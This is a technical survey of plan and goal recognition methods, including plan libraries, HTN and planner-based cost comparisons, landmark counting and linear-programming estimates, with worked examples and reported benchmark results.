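### Actions that should have happened by now

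A list of likely plans doesn't show how an agent carries them out. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, model this process for the operator of an imaginary space station. To increase power, the operator can open panel 1 and start generator B. To raise the oxygen level, the operator can take the same two steps and then start the oxygen generator. To raise the temperature, the operator checks it and then turns up the thermostat.

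In their model, the agent first chooses one or more goals and a method for each. The actions it could take next form a pending set. The agent picks one of them at random, which removes that action from the set and may add the next step of the same plan. The recogniser works backwards from the observed actions to the goals that would have put them in the pending set.

Because the set can hold steps from several plans, the agent can switch between them. If the operator opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature, the recogniser assigns a probability of 1 to the goal of raising the temperature, and 0.66 each to the goals of more power and more oxygen. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because the operator can have several goals at once.

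The model also learns from actions that don't happen. Suppose the operator opens panel 1, starts generator B and then turns to the temperature. The probabilities change as follows:

| Latest action seen | Increase power | Raise oxygen level |
|---|---|---|
| Start generator B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Check temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Turn up thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

If the operator had wanted oxygen, starting the oxygen generator would have been pending since generator B came on, and the operator would have passed it over twice. Kautz and Allen's method would stay at "power or oxygen" throughout, because it cannot represent that an action hasn't happened yet.

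Two other features matter for explaining behaviour. Goldman and colleagues allow an agent to do something for its own sake, since operators with nothing else to do often glance at their gauges. A temperature check therefore doesn't prove that anyone wants to change the temperature. They also distinguish the agent's actions from those of a program helping it. In one example, an observed action fits two plans, each with a probability of 0.67. If the agent then takes a step that belongs to only one plan, the probability of the other falls to 0.33, but if the helper takes that step, neither probability changes.

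Tracking every combination of goals and half-finished plans takes a lot of computation. Geib points out in *Using Lexicalized Grammars and Headedness for Approximate Plan Recognition* that almost every attack on a computer network starts with scanning it, so the first actions reveal little about which attack is coming. With some libraries, the number of possible explanations grows exponentially. Geib's program, ELEXIR, parses actions much as a grammar parses words, and builds only as much of a plan as the observed actions require. But recognisers designed for efficiency can provide less detail. Mirsky and Gal (2016), in *SLIM*, note that Geib's method and YAPPR, another such recogniser, output probabilities rather than complete plans. Someone who wants to explain an action would then lose the structure that the library was supposed to provide.

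### Searching the library with a planner

A hierarchical task network (HTN) combines a library with the preconditions and effects of STRIPS. A recogniser using one can therefore reject a plan that follows the recipe but is impossible in the current state. Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2018), in *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, turn recognition into a problem that an ordinary HTN planner can solve:

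1. They add a new task at the top whose methods are the candidate goals, so the planner has to choose one. A candidate can combine several tasks, such as making pasta and making sauce, with their steps interleaved.
2. They make a marked copy of each observed action. Each copy produces a fact that the next copy needs, which fixes their order.
3. They add a dummy action at the end that needs the fact produced by the last copy. Every finished plan must now include all the observations.
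4. They run the planner once. The goal it chose is the recognised goal, and the plan it found includes a prediction of the remaining actions.

If the observer may have missed something, the planner can insert other actions between the observed ones.

Höller and colleagues tested the method on 100 plans from each of two benchmarks. Monroe is about emergency response and has ten types of goal, which become nearly 2,000 goals once the people and places are filled in. Kitchen has more than 1,000 combinations of starters, main dishes and desserts. The planner solved 84% of the Monroe problems, with a median time of 43 seconds, and 99% of the Kitchen problems, with a median of 3.7 seconds. With a random 20% of the observations deleted, it solved 61% of the Monroe problems and 85% of the Kitchen problems.

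On Monroe, the recogniser was much better at identifying the type of goal than its details. The main cause was a single task, providing heat to a person. The method for this task turns on the electricity and heating where the person is, but the person does not appear in any of its actions. If two people are in the same place, no recogniser can work out which one the heat is for. The library was written for generating plans, where this causes no trouble.

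### The 2026 probabilistic version

Höller and colleagues' recogniser returns one plan, which tends to be short. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) object in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* that the shortest plan can belong to the wrong goal. Suppose a cook can make soup in four steps, but the only soup plan that fits the observed actions takes eight. The actions also fit the quickest way to make stew, which takes ten steps. The shortest plan that fits is for soup, but a cook who wanted soup would have had little reason to take four extra steps.

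Their framework, published in April, instead gives each candidate goal a posterior. It assumes that a goal $G$ leads to the observations $O$ in three stages:

- **Decomposition:** the agent breaks the goal down into a set of actions, $N$, by choosing a method for each task. It is Boltzmann-rational, which means it chooses cheaper methods with exponentially higher probability but sometimes chooses more expensive ones.
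- **Ordering:** it turns those actions into a plan, $p$, by repeatedly picking at random from the ones it can currently take.
- **Observation:** it carries out an unknown number of the plan's steps, and the observer sees all or some of them.

For a task $X$ with methods $m$, each costing $c(m)$, the choice in the decomposition stage has the probability

$$P(m \mid X) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(m)}}{\sum_{m'} e^{-\beta c(m')}}$$

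where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for cheap methods. With $I$ as the initial state, the three stages give

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{\sum_{N,p} P(N \mid G)\,P(p \mid N, I)\,P(O \mid p)}{\sum_{N,p} P(N \mid G)\,P(p \mid N, I)}$$

The denominator corrects for choices that lead to no workable plan. Both sums usually have far too many terms to compute, so the program compares just one term from each: the best plan that includes the observations and the best plan overall. For stew these are the same plan, but for soup they are four steps apart, which counts against soup. An HTN planner finds both plans, but it looks for the lowest-cost plan, which isn't always the most probable. To save time, the program makes this comparison for at most five candidate goals.

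On Kitchen, with no observations missing, the true goal was among the answers in the following percentages of cases:

| Answers counted | 20% of plan seen | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Höller and colleagues, only answer | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| Three-stage model, top answer | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| Three-stage model, top three | 19.8 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 96.3 |
| Three-stage model, top five | 22.3 | 72.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

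Zhang, Ip and colleagues emphasise the top-three and top-five results, but these give their method three or five guesses and the older method only one. With one guess each, the new method is better early in the plan and worse later on. They suggest this is because the benchmark's agents minimise cost, whereas their model assumes a less careful agent. A simplified version that compares only plan costs did reach 91.3% at the 80% mark. However, Höller and colleagues say the planner that generated their Kitchen plans could return suboptimal ones, so the mismatch may not be the whole reason. The new method also took an average of 23.9 seconds per problem, compared with 5.1 for the older method.

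The results on Monroe are similar. After 10% of the plan, the true goal was among the new method's top three 65% of the time, while the older method's single answer was right 30% of the time. Both reached 100% after 30% of the plan. The comparison excludes problems on which the older method took more than 500 seconds.

The researchers also showed that a single stray action can badly mislead the older recogniser. It correctly identified a cook making spaghetti carbonara. When they inserted one action, adding milk to a second pan, it inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they instead inserted adding spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation. The new framework can in theory keep carbonara as a possibility in both cases, but only with a planner that can insert actions from outside the recipe. They had no such planner, so they could not test this.

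### What each action is for

A plan library can explain why the space-station operator opened panel 1, which the goal alone cannot. The operator opened the panel to start generator B, and started the generator to increase power. If the goal is oxygen, the same two actions prepare for starting the oxygen generator. This kind of explanation is closer to what Zhang, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4 for, which was why an agent took one particular action. Predictions of the remaining steps are less certain. Höller and colleagues found that their planner missed actions more often than it predicted wrong ones, probably because it favours short plans.

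This method depends on somebody writing the library and on the agent following a plan in it. In Kautz's cookbook, boiling appears only in pasta dishes, so he concludes that anyone boiling water is making a pasta dish. He would wrongly conclude the same about a person making tea. In the rescue scene, a recogniser whose library contained only Search and Rescue would have no correct explanation for the engineer that walks in a fixed pattern, and could easily attribute a rescue motive to it, as GPT-4 did.

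Kautz limited his theory to "stereotypical behavior" because a recogniser that could assemble new plans from preconditions and effects would have infinitely many to consider, and in 1991 he had no way to control that search. Ramírez and Geffner later used a planner for the search and did without the library.

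## How does a recogniser infer goals by running a planner?

A planner is a program that takes an initial state, a model of the available actions and a goal, and searches for a plan that reaches the goal. Ramírez and Geffner run a planner twice for each candidate goal. One run finds the cheapest plan for the goal. The other finds the cheapest plan for the goal that also contains all the observed actions in the right order. If $c(G)$ and $c(G, O)$ are the costs of these two plans, the test is

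$$\text{keep } G \iff c(G, O) = c(G)$$

On the room map, the two costs are equal for I and K but not for C.

### How observations become goals

An ordinary planner accepts a goal, but not an instruction to include particular actions on the way. Ramírez and Geffner therefore rewrite the planning problem so that each observation becomes an extra fact to achieve:

1. For each observed action, they add a new fact meaning "the plan has accounted for this observation". It is false at the start, and once true it stays true.
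2. They add a copy of the observed action. The copy does everything the original does, and also makes the new fact true.
3. They give each copy after the first an extra precondition, which is the fact for the observation before it. This preserves the order.
4. They add all the new facts to the goal.

On the map, the copy of move(A, B) makes a fact such as seen(A, B) true. The copy of move(F, G) requires seen(A, B) and makes seen(F, G) true. To find the optimal route to K that fits the observations, the planner looks for a plan that achieves at(K), seen(A, B) and seen(F, G). It can insert any other moves in between, because the original actions are still available. The marked copies in Höller and colleagues' method for plan libraries work similarly.

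The same approach can handle other kinds of evidence. If the observer saw a fact rather than an action, Ramírez and Geffner add a dummy action that has this fact as both its precondition and its effect, and treat that action as observed. If the observer did not see an action that they could not have missed, such as opening a door with an alarm, Ramírez and Geffner delete the action from the model, so the planner searches only for plans that do not use it.

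### Year, yeast or tray?

Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the test with a tower of six lettered blocks. From top to bottom, the letters are S, T, A, R, E and Y. An agent wants to build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray" from top to bottom. It can hold one block at a time, and lifting a block or putting one down costs 1. An observer sees three actions:

- The agent lifts T off A.
- Later, it lifts R off E.
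- Later still, it picks T up from the table.

All three words require the agent to take the old tower apart, so lifting T and R doesn't help distinguish between them. The goal becomes clear when the agent picks T up again. An efficient agent would leave T on the table for "year", which has no T, and could do the same for "yeast", where T is the bottom letter. In "tray", T goes on top, so the agent has to leave it on the table until the other three letters are in place and then pick it up again. "Tray" is therefore the only word with an optimal plan that contains all three actions.

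Ramírez and Geffner report that the shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. When the plan must include the observations, the number stays at 14 for "tray" and rises for the other two words. Counting by hand gives 16 for "tray", because T, A and R each have to move twice, S and E each move once, and every move takes two actions. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result, because the count for "tray" is 16 with or without the observations.

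The exact test is slow because it has to find plans that are guaranteed to be optimal. On the larger set of word problems, it took 20 to 24 minutes per problem on average. Ramírez and Geffner also modified a faster planner that does not guarantee an optimal plan, and kept the goals whose plans included the most observations. This took between 8 and 24 seconds. They measured agreement between the two methods as the number of goals that both kept, divided by the number that at least one kept. Agreement ranged from 59% to 96% on the word problems and from 85% to 100% on the other three tasks.

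### Libraries as a special case

A planner can also search a plan library. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, written in 2009 and published in 2016) translates a library into ordinary STRIPS actions that start and finish each task. The planner's goal is to finish the top-level task. Every action has zero cost, because a library plan should count even if it is longer than necessary.

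They tried this on libraries for four tactics in simulated football, such as a frontal attack. The planner took 0.2 seconds or less on average to decide whether a library could explain a sequence of actions. It correctly found no explanation for a player who kicked five times in a row, because none of the libraries contained such a plan.

### An agent that wastes a step

The equal-cost test can reject the true goal, and sometimes every goal, if the observer sees the agent take even one unnecessary step. This is because the lowest-cost plan that includes the step can cost more than the lowest-cost plan overall.

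This happens in the Noisy Walk example from Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid and walks to one of six goals, A to F. Horizontal and vertical steps cost 1, and diagonal steps cost $\sqrt{2}$. The agent eventually reaches E, but its path isn't a lowest-cost path to any of the six goals, so the 2009 test would reject them all, including E.

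The 2010 method gives each goal a probability instead. It still compares two plans per goal, but one of them is different. Let $c(G, \overline{O})$ be the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that does *not* comply with the observations, which means that it misses at least one of them or has them in the wrong order. The cost difference is

$$\Delta(G, O) = c(G, O) - c(G, \overline{O})$$

A large positive difference means that an agent pursuing $G$ could have had a much lower plan cost by acting differently, while a negative difference means that acting differently would have raised the plan cost.

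To find both plans, Ramírez and Geffner add an effect to each observed action, instead of using copies of the actions as in the 2009 version. The action makes its "accounted for" fact true if the fact for the preceding observation is already true. The fact for the last observation is then true at the end of a plan if and only if the plan contains all the observations in order. The planner solves one problem whose goal includes this fact and another whose goal requires it to be false. This works with an unmodified planner, whereas the 2009 experiments used altered ones.

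### From costs to probabilities

Ramírez and Geffner then assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational:

$$P(O \mid G) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta\, c(G, O)} \qquad P(\overline{O} \mid G) = \alpha\, e^{-\beta\, c(G, \overline{O})}$$

As before, a larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for cheap plans. The agent either complies with the observations or doesn't, so the two probabilities add up to 1. This fixes the constant $\alpha$ and leaves a formula that depends only on the cost difference:

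$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta(G, O)}}$$

If complying and not complying have the same cost, the probability is one half. It falls towards 0 as the relative cost of complying increases and rises towards 1 as that cost decreases. Bayes' rule then converts these likelihoods into a posterior. With equal priors, the most likely goal is the one with the smallest cost difference.

After six steps of Noisy Walk, the minimum cost of reaching goal A is $7 + 3\sqrt{2}$, or about 11.24, for a path that includes those steps and $1 + 5\sqrt{2}$, or about 8.07, for one that doesn't. The difference is about 3.17, so with $\beta = 1$ the likelihood is $1/(1 + e^{3.17})$, or about 0.04. For goal C, the difference is $2(\sqrt{2} - 1)$, or about 0.83, which gives a likelihood of about 0.30. If the two goals were equally probable at the start, C is now about 7.6 times as probable as A.

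That ratio depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Likelihood for A | Likelihood for C | C compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.1 times as probable |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 7.6 times as probable |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 91 times as probable |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the confidence varies. The right value of $\beta$ also depends on the units of cost. On maps with average shortest-path costs between 230 and 370, Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, found that $\beta = 1$ tended to produce probabilities of 0 or 1, while $\beta = 0.01$ made all the goals look about equally likely. They settled on 0.1. Using the posterior to measure certainty, and not just to rank goals, therefore requires some way to choose $\beta$.

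In Noisy Walk, A, B and C are the most likely goals until step 3. C and D lead after step 7, and after step 11 only E is left. The method tolerates a wandering agent, but it doesn't identify the destination until late in the walk.

### Why compare with a plan that avoids the observations?

At the end of their 2009 paper, Ramírez and Geffner had suggested a simpler measure, $c(G, O) - c(G)$, which is how much more the cheapest plan that fits the observations costs than the cheapest plan overall. They use another grid, in which the agent can't move diagonally, to explain why they rejected it. Goal M is directly above the agent, L is above and to the left, and R is above and to the right. The agent's first move is up.

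This move lies on an optimal path to all three goals, so the simpler measure is zero for each of them. But the move ought to count in favour of M, because an agent going to M has no other optimal first move, while an agent going to L or R could just as well have started sideways. Masters and Sardina give costs for a similar grid, where a path to M has a cost of 10 if it includes the observations and at least 12 if it does not. The 2010 difference is $-2$ for M and 0 for L and R. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, M has a probability of 47% and the other two have 27% each.

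An agent can therefore act with perfect efficiency and still have its true goal ranked below another. Suppose it is going to R and starts by moving up. The method will favour M, because an agent heading for M is more likely to make that move. Ramírez and Geffner consider this entirely reasonable, and it is, given only one move. The 2009 test would have kept all three goals, including the right one.

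### Only the best plan counts

The exact likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all plans for a goal that comply with the observations. Computing this sum is usually impractical, so Ramírez and Geffner use only the lowest-cost plan that complies with the observations and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, and assume that each outweighs the rest of its kind. The assumption is reasonable if low-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones and there is only one lowest-cost plan of each kind.

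They also describe a case where the formula gives the wrong probability. Suppose a goal has four plans with the same cost, and only one of them fits the observations. An agent choosing among them at random would produce the observations a quarter of the time. The formula returns one half, because it compares just one plan that fits with one that doesn't, and the two cost the same.

Grids make this problem much worse because they contain many equally short routes. Masters and Sardina construct a grid with two shortest paths to goal L and 3,003 to goal R. An agent heading for L has only two routes to choose from, so seeing it on one of them should strongly favour L. But the formula treats L and R as equally likely, because each has at least one shortest path that avoids the observations. Zhang, Ip and colleagues' framework for plan libraries simplifies in the same way, by using only the best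 plans.

### Results on six tasks

Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method with three ways of finding the plans. One used HSP\*, an optimal planner that always found a lowest-cost plan. The other two used LAMA, a faster planner. In anytime mode, LAMA kept searching for lower-cost plans for up to 240 seconds per recognition problem, and in greedy mode it stopped at the first plan it found.

Three of the tasks were versions of the word, key and package tasks from 2009. The other three were hand translations of existing plan libraries. They involved inferring which servers a hacker was attacking and how, what a student was doing from movements around a campus, and whether someone in a kitchen was making breakfast, lunch or dinner. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent, spread, and seconds per problem.

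| Task (candidate goals) | Actions seen | Optimal | Anytime | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (20) | 10% | 100 / 6.0 / 1,184 | 75 / 4.75 / 228 | 0 / 1.67 / 53 |
| | 50% | 100 / 2.23 / 1,423 | 100 / 2.23 / 242 | 54 / 1.23 / 53 |
| Keys (7.5 on average) | 10% | 75 / 1.38 / 73 | 75 / 1.38 / 22 | 75 / 1.38 / 4 |
| | 50% | 100 / 1.0 / 203 | 100 / 1.0 / 72 | 100 / 1.0 / 9 |
| Hacker (15) | 10% | 100 / 1.8 / 26 | 100 / 1.8 / 62 | 100 / 2.2 / 4 |
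| | 50% | 100 / 1.0 / 104 | 100 / 1.0 / 195 | 100 / 1.0 / 4 |
| Packages (10) | 10% | 90 / 2.3 / 121 | 90 / 2.3 / 215 | 60 / 1.8 / 4 |
| | 50% | 100 / 1.2 / 813 | 100 / 1.2 / 239 | 100 / 1.2 / 5 |
| Campus (2) | 10% | 93 / 1.33 / 0.7 | 93 / 1.33 / 1.0 | 67 / 1.27 / 0.7 |
| | 50% | 100 / 1.0 / 1.1 | 100 / 1.0 / 1.3 | 80 / 1.13 / 0.8 |
| Kitchen (3) | 10% | 88 / 1.25 / 78 | 88 / 1.25 / 81 | 88 / 1.25 / 1.6 |
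| | 50% | 100 / 1.33 / 219 | 100 / 1.33 / 81 | 100 / 1.27 / 0.7 |

With half the actions visible, the optimal planner ranked the true goal top on every problem. With only 10% visible, it sometimes ranked another goal higher, which can happen even when every plan cost is correct.

Ramírez and Geffner write that the anytime planner matched the optimal planner's quality "in much less time". Their figures only partly support this. The anytime planner was less accurate on the word task at 10% observability, and it was slower than the optimal planner on the hacker and campus tasks at every level of observability. They also describe the greedy planner as not far behind in quality. This holds for the keys, hacker and kitchen tasks, but on the word task its accuracy was zero at 10% observability and only 73% with the whole plan observed. The method subtracts one plan cost from another, so a plan that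 is a few actions too long can change which goal ranks first.

The tests were also small. Ramírez and Geffner say that each average covers 15 problems, but an accuracy of 75% is impossible with 15 problems, so some of the averages must cover fewer. More importantly, they took the observations in the first four tasks from optimal plans. They developed the method to tolerate wasted effort, but only the campus and kitchen agents wasted any, and those tasks have just two and three candidate goals. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the method identifies a wasteful agent's goal from a long list.

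The method is also slow. It solves two planning problems per goal, so 20 possible words require 40 planning problems, all of which must be solved again after each new observation. When the complete plan was visible, the optimal planner took 35 minutes per word problem on the computers of the time.

### A simpler subtraction

The plan that avoids the observations is the awkward part of the calculation, especially for navigation. Standard route-finding programs can go through a series of places, but they have no built-in way to find the best route that misses at least one of them. In 2017, Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, went back to the measure that Ramírez and Geffner had rejected:

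$$\Delta_1(G, O) = c(G, O) - c(G)$$

They proved that it gives exactly the same number as the 2010 difference in all but one situation. There are three possibilities:

- **The observed behaviour is wasteful.** No cheapest plan contains the observations, so the cheapest plan overall is also the cheapest plan that avoids them. The two measures are equal.
- **The behaviour is efficient, but so are some alternatives.** At least one cheapest plan avoids the observations, so the measures are again equal.
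- **Every cheapest plan contains the observations.** Avoiding them costs extra, so the 2010 difference is negative while the simpler one is zero.

Even in the last case, the goals' ranking stays the same if the observed behaviour would be wasteful for every other goal. The ranking can change only if the behaviour is efficient for several goals and necessary for at least one, as with L, M and R.

Masters and Sardina argue that this exception rarely matters, and it never came up in their randomly generated tests. They took maps of connected rooms and of landscapes from the video game StarCraft, added extra destinations and generated slightly inefficient paths. Both formulas always gave identical probabilities, and they measured the simpler one as 4.5 to 14 times as fast in the rooms and 5 to 19 times as fast in the landscapes. The exact speedup depends on how they programmed the search for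 a path that avoids the observations. Part of it doesn't, because the cost $c(G)$ is the same whatever the agent does. A program can therefore compute it once in advance and then needs only one new plan per goal after each observation.

Masters and Sardina (2019) show that the proof also covers general planning problems, where the exception should be even rarer because agents can often do things in a different order. For example, someone cooking pasta can fill the pan before or after opening the packet. If an observer sees one order, the other is an equally good plan that doesn't match the observations.

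The exception is common on railways, though. Suppose a passenger boards a Circle Line train at Edgware Road in London and an observer sees them at Great Portland Street. They could be going to King's Cross, Moorgate or Liverpool Street, which come in that order along the line. The simpler formula ranks all three equally. The 2010 formula puts King's Cross first, because going the other way round the circle would add most to that journey. Masters and Sardina doubt whether this conclusion is valid. It is valid if passengers sometimes take the long way round, because that would add least to the journey to Liverpool Street. If they never do, the sighting doesn't favour any of the three.

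### Recognition from a single location

For navigation, Masters and Sardina go a step further and drop the agent's history. Let $s$ be the starting point and $n$ the agent's current location. Any route to $G$ that fits the observations consists of a route from $s$ through the observed places to $n$, followed by a route from $n$ to $G$. The cost of reaching $n$ is the same for every goal, so it can't affect which goal ranks higher. Removing it leaves

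$$\Delta_2(G, n) = c(n, G) - c(s, G)$$

This is the agent's remaining distance to a goal minus its distance at the start. The most likely goal is the one whose distance has fallen the most. The probabilities can differ from those of the other formulas, but the ranking of goals is the same as with $\Delta_1$.

An airport could therefore compute in advance which gate is the likeliest for someone standing at any given spot, provided that it knows which entrance they used. It could also draw a boundary around a gate within which that gate is always the likeliest. For two gates $G$ and $G'$, the distance from $G$ to the boundary is

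$$r = \frac{c(G, G') + c(s, G) - c(s, G')}{2}$$

In Masters and Sardina's example, one goal is 11 steps from the start, the other is 8 steps from the start, and the two goals are 9 steps apart. The radius is 6 for the farther goal and 3 for the nearer one. The farther goal has the larger radius because someone who wanted the nearer goal would have little reason to be around the farther one.

Dropping the history is a drawback for explaining behaviour. The goals are ranked the same for a traveller who walked straight to a spot near gate 5 as for one who zigzagged past every other gate first. The 2010 formula also ranks them the same for both travellers, except in the rare cases where the two formulas' rankings differ. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that gate 5 arguably deserves a higher probability for the direct walker.

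The single-location formula also fails when a location doesn't capture everything relevant about the agent's state. In another of their examples, someone loads a gun and then arrives at an airport, and the candidate goals are shooting an ambassador and going on holiday. The last observation alone fits both goals equally well. The formula that uses the whole sequence gives the shooting a higher probability, because loading a gun is a wasted action for a holidaymaker.

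### What costs cannot capture

Some actions are informative even though they aren't steps towards any candidate goal. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a person who drinks two beers on the sofa and then walks through the kitchen and hallway to the toilet. The candidate goals are preparing a meal, watching television, taking a shower and using the toilet.

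After the 28 actions of fetching and drinking the beer, the 2010 method gave each goal a probability of 25%. The shower and the toilet remained tied until the person was standing next to the toilet, when the toilet rose to 73%. Without the beer in the record, it reached 65% at the same point. This small difference comes from the shape of the likelihood formula. Drinking is an equally wasteful detour for all four goals, so it can't favour one over another. A person would guess the toilet much earlier, knowing that people often need it after drinking. The formula could include that knowledge only through the priors, which Wilken and colleagues, like Ramírez and Geffner, set equal.

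A planner-based recogniser can also predict the agent's next steps, since the planner produces a complete plan for each goal. But it assumes that the agent will be efficient from then on. Masters and Sardina imagine a traveller from Melbourne, bound for either Sydney or Adelaide, who is seen at Lakes Entrance, on the coast to the east. The recogniser correctly infers Sydney, but predicts that the traveller will turn inland towards Bombala because that is the most efficient way to continue. A recogniser with a plan library that contained the scenic route would predict Eden, the next town along the coast.

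## How can goals be recognised without planning for each one?

Ramírez and Geffner's method solves two planning problems for every candidate goal. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proved that finding the goals with the smallest cost difference is PSPACE-complete, making it as hard as planning itself. No known algorithm solves every problem of that difficulty in a reasonable time.

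Some recognisers estimate an agent's progress towards each goal without computing a plan. Others do most of their computation in advance, by learning how agents behave when they pursue each goal.

### Counting landmarks

A landmark is a fact or action that occurs in every plan for a goal. For example, a box that has to cross the country by plane must be inside the plane at some point, whatever route the truck takes to the airport. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi find landmarks for each candidate goal once, then count how many the agent has achieved.

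Finding every landmark would be as hard as planning. They therefore use an older algorithm that finds only some of them, but quickly:

1. It starts with the facts in the goal, which are landmarks by definition.
2. It looks up all the actions that could make a landmark true. If they share a precondition, that precondition may be a landmark too.
3. To check, it removes every action that achieves the precondition. If the goal is now out of reach, the precondition is a landmark.
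4. It repeats this until it gets back to the initial state.

Step 3 is fast because the algorithm assumes that actions never make facts false. If the goal cannot be reached even under this assumption, it cannot be reached in the real problem.

Pereira and colleagues illustrate the count with lettered blocks. At the start, D sits on B, E sits on A, and R and S are on the table. The agent wants to build a tower that spells "red", "bed" or "sad" from top to bottom. An observer sees it lift E off A and put E on D. The algorithm finds ten landmarks for "red":

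- Four were true before the agent moved: R is clear (nothing is on top of it); R is clear and on the table while the hand is empty; D is clear on top of B while the hand is empty; and E is clear on top of A while the hand is empty.
- The two observed actions achieve two more: the agent holds E while D is clear, and E is on D.
- Four remain: the agent holds D, D is on the table, the agent holds R while E is clear, and R is on E.

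That makes six out of ten for "red". Pereira and colleagues count five out of ten for "bed" and five out of eleven for "sad", so "red" has the highest ratio.

They turn this count into two slightly different scores. The goal completion score works out the share of landmarks achieved for each fact in the goal and averages the shares:

$$h(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \frac{|A_g|}{|L_g|}$$

where $L_g$ is the set of landmarks for the fact $g$ and $A_g$ is the set of those achieved. "Red" consists of four facts with shares of 1/1, 3/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which average 0.67. The uniqueness score gives less weight to landmarks that several goals have in common. A landmark of all three words counts one third, while one that belongs only to "red" counts in full.

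| Score | "Red" | "Bed" | "Sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| Goal completion | 67% | 54% | 58% |
| Uniqueness | 58% | 42% | 44% |

"Red" ranks first on all three scores, but some of its lead does not come from the agent's behaviour. Before the agent moves, "red" already has four of its ten landmarks and "sad" has four of its eleven, so the simple count would already favour "red". Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited*, found that ignoring landmarks already achieved in the initial state improves recognition.

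The method can fill in some steps that the observer missed. If a robot has to pass through A, B and C in that order to reach D, and the observer sees it arrive at C, the program counts A and B as reached too. If the observer sees every action, the true goal always has the highest goal completion score, although other goals may tie with it. This guarantee does not cover cases where one candidate goal lies on the way to another. A robot walking to the far end of a corridor first achieves all the landmarks for the middle, so the middle has the higher score until the robot is well past it.

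A landmark recogniser returns no plan, so it is less useful than a planner for explaining behaviour. The remaining landmarks partly substitute for a plan because they show what the agent still has to do, unless it has already done some of it unseen. In the example, the observer missed the agent putting D on the table.

### How fast and how accurate is it?

Pereira and colleagues tested the method on 15 planning tasks. It took at most about 0.7 seconds per problem, including the time to find the landmarks. On the same problems, Ramírez and Geffner's fast 2009 method took up to about 25 seconds, and their 2010 method took up to about 1,200 seconds, the time limit.

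Finding the landmarks can take longer than this. In *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023), it took 169.5 seconds on average for a dataset of kitchen activities. But a recogniser has to do it only once, and each new observation then took far less time to process than with the planner-based method. *The More the Merrier?!* compared several algorithms for finding landmarks and concluded that the quality of the landmarks generally matters more than their number.

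The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Pereira and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than almost all the others when it returned every goal within 20 percentage points of the best score. But it sometimes returned more goals than its competitors, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. When the observer saw 30% of the actions or fewer, the method's accuracy was similar to or worse than that of the others on all but two of the tasks. A record of two or three actions may not contain any landmarks.

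### Estimating plan costs with a linear program

Meneguzzi and colleagues keep the idea of comparing costs but estimate the costs instead of searching for plans. They ask how many times a plan would have to use each action and ignore the order. Let $Y_a$ be the number of times the plan uses action $a$, and $c(a)$ the cost of that action. A simplified version of their calculation is

$$\min \sum_a c(a)\,Y_a \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a \in L} Y_a \ge 1 \;\text{ for each } L, \qquad Y_a \ge n_a \;\text{ for each } a$$

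Each $L$ is a set of actions, and every plan must include at least one of them. The number of times the observer saw action $a$ is $n_a$. Every plan that fits the observations satisfies these constraints, so the result never exceeds the lowest cost of any such plan. The action counts can be fractional because this makes the calculation a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

The recogniser solves the program with and without the observations and picks the goals with the smallest difference between the two results, much as Masters and Sardina do with exact costs. Both results are underestimates of the true costs, so the ranking can still be wrong.

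The researchers published the basic approach in 2021, and their 2024 article adds landmarks for the observed actions themselves. If the agent opened a locked door, for example, it must have had the key, so the plan must include some way of getting it. On clean records of optimal plans, this addition raised the method's average agreement with the reference answers from 0.77 to 0.80, using the measure from Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 work.

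The approach can also ignore observations that don't fit. In one example, one of eight observations is false, and an optimal plan for either goal has a cost of 3. When the recogniser has to account for all eight observations, the estimated cost is 13 for the true goal and 11 for the other, so it picks the wrong one. If it may ignore one observation in five, it has to account for only seven. The estimates then fall to 7 for the true goal and 9 for the other, so it picks the true goal.

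Meneguzzi and colleagues compared the three kinds of recogniser on 12 planning tasks. The last column gives the average after they added random false actions to the records:

| Agreement with the reference answers | 10% seen | 50% seen | 100% seen | Average | Average with false actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-based (2010 method) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Landmarks | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
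| Linear program | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

With few observations, the linear program does as well as the planner and much better than counting landmarks. It is also the best of the three when the record contains false actions, but the researchers helped it by setting it to expect 20% false observations, the rate at which they had added them. Outside the laboratory, a user would have to guess that rate.

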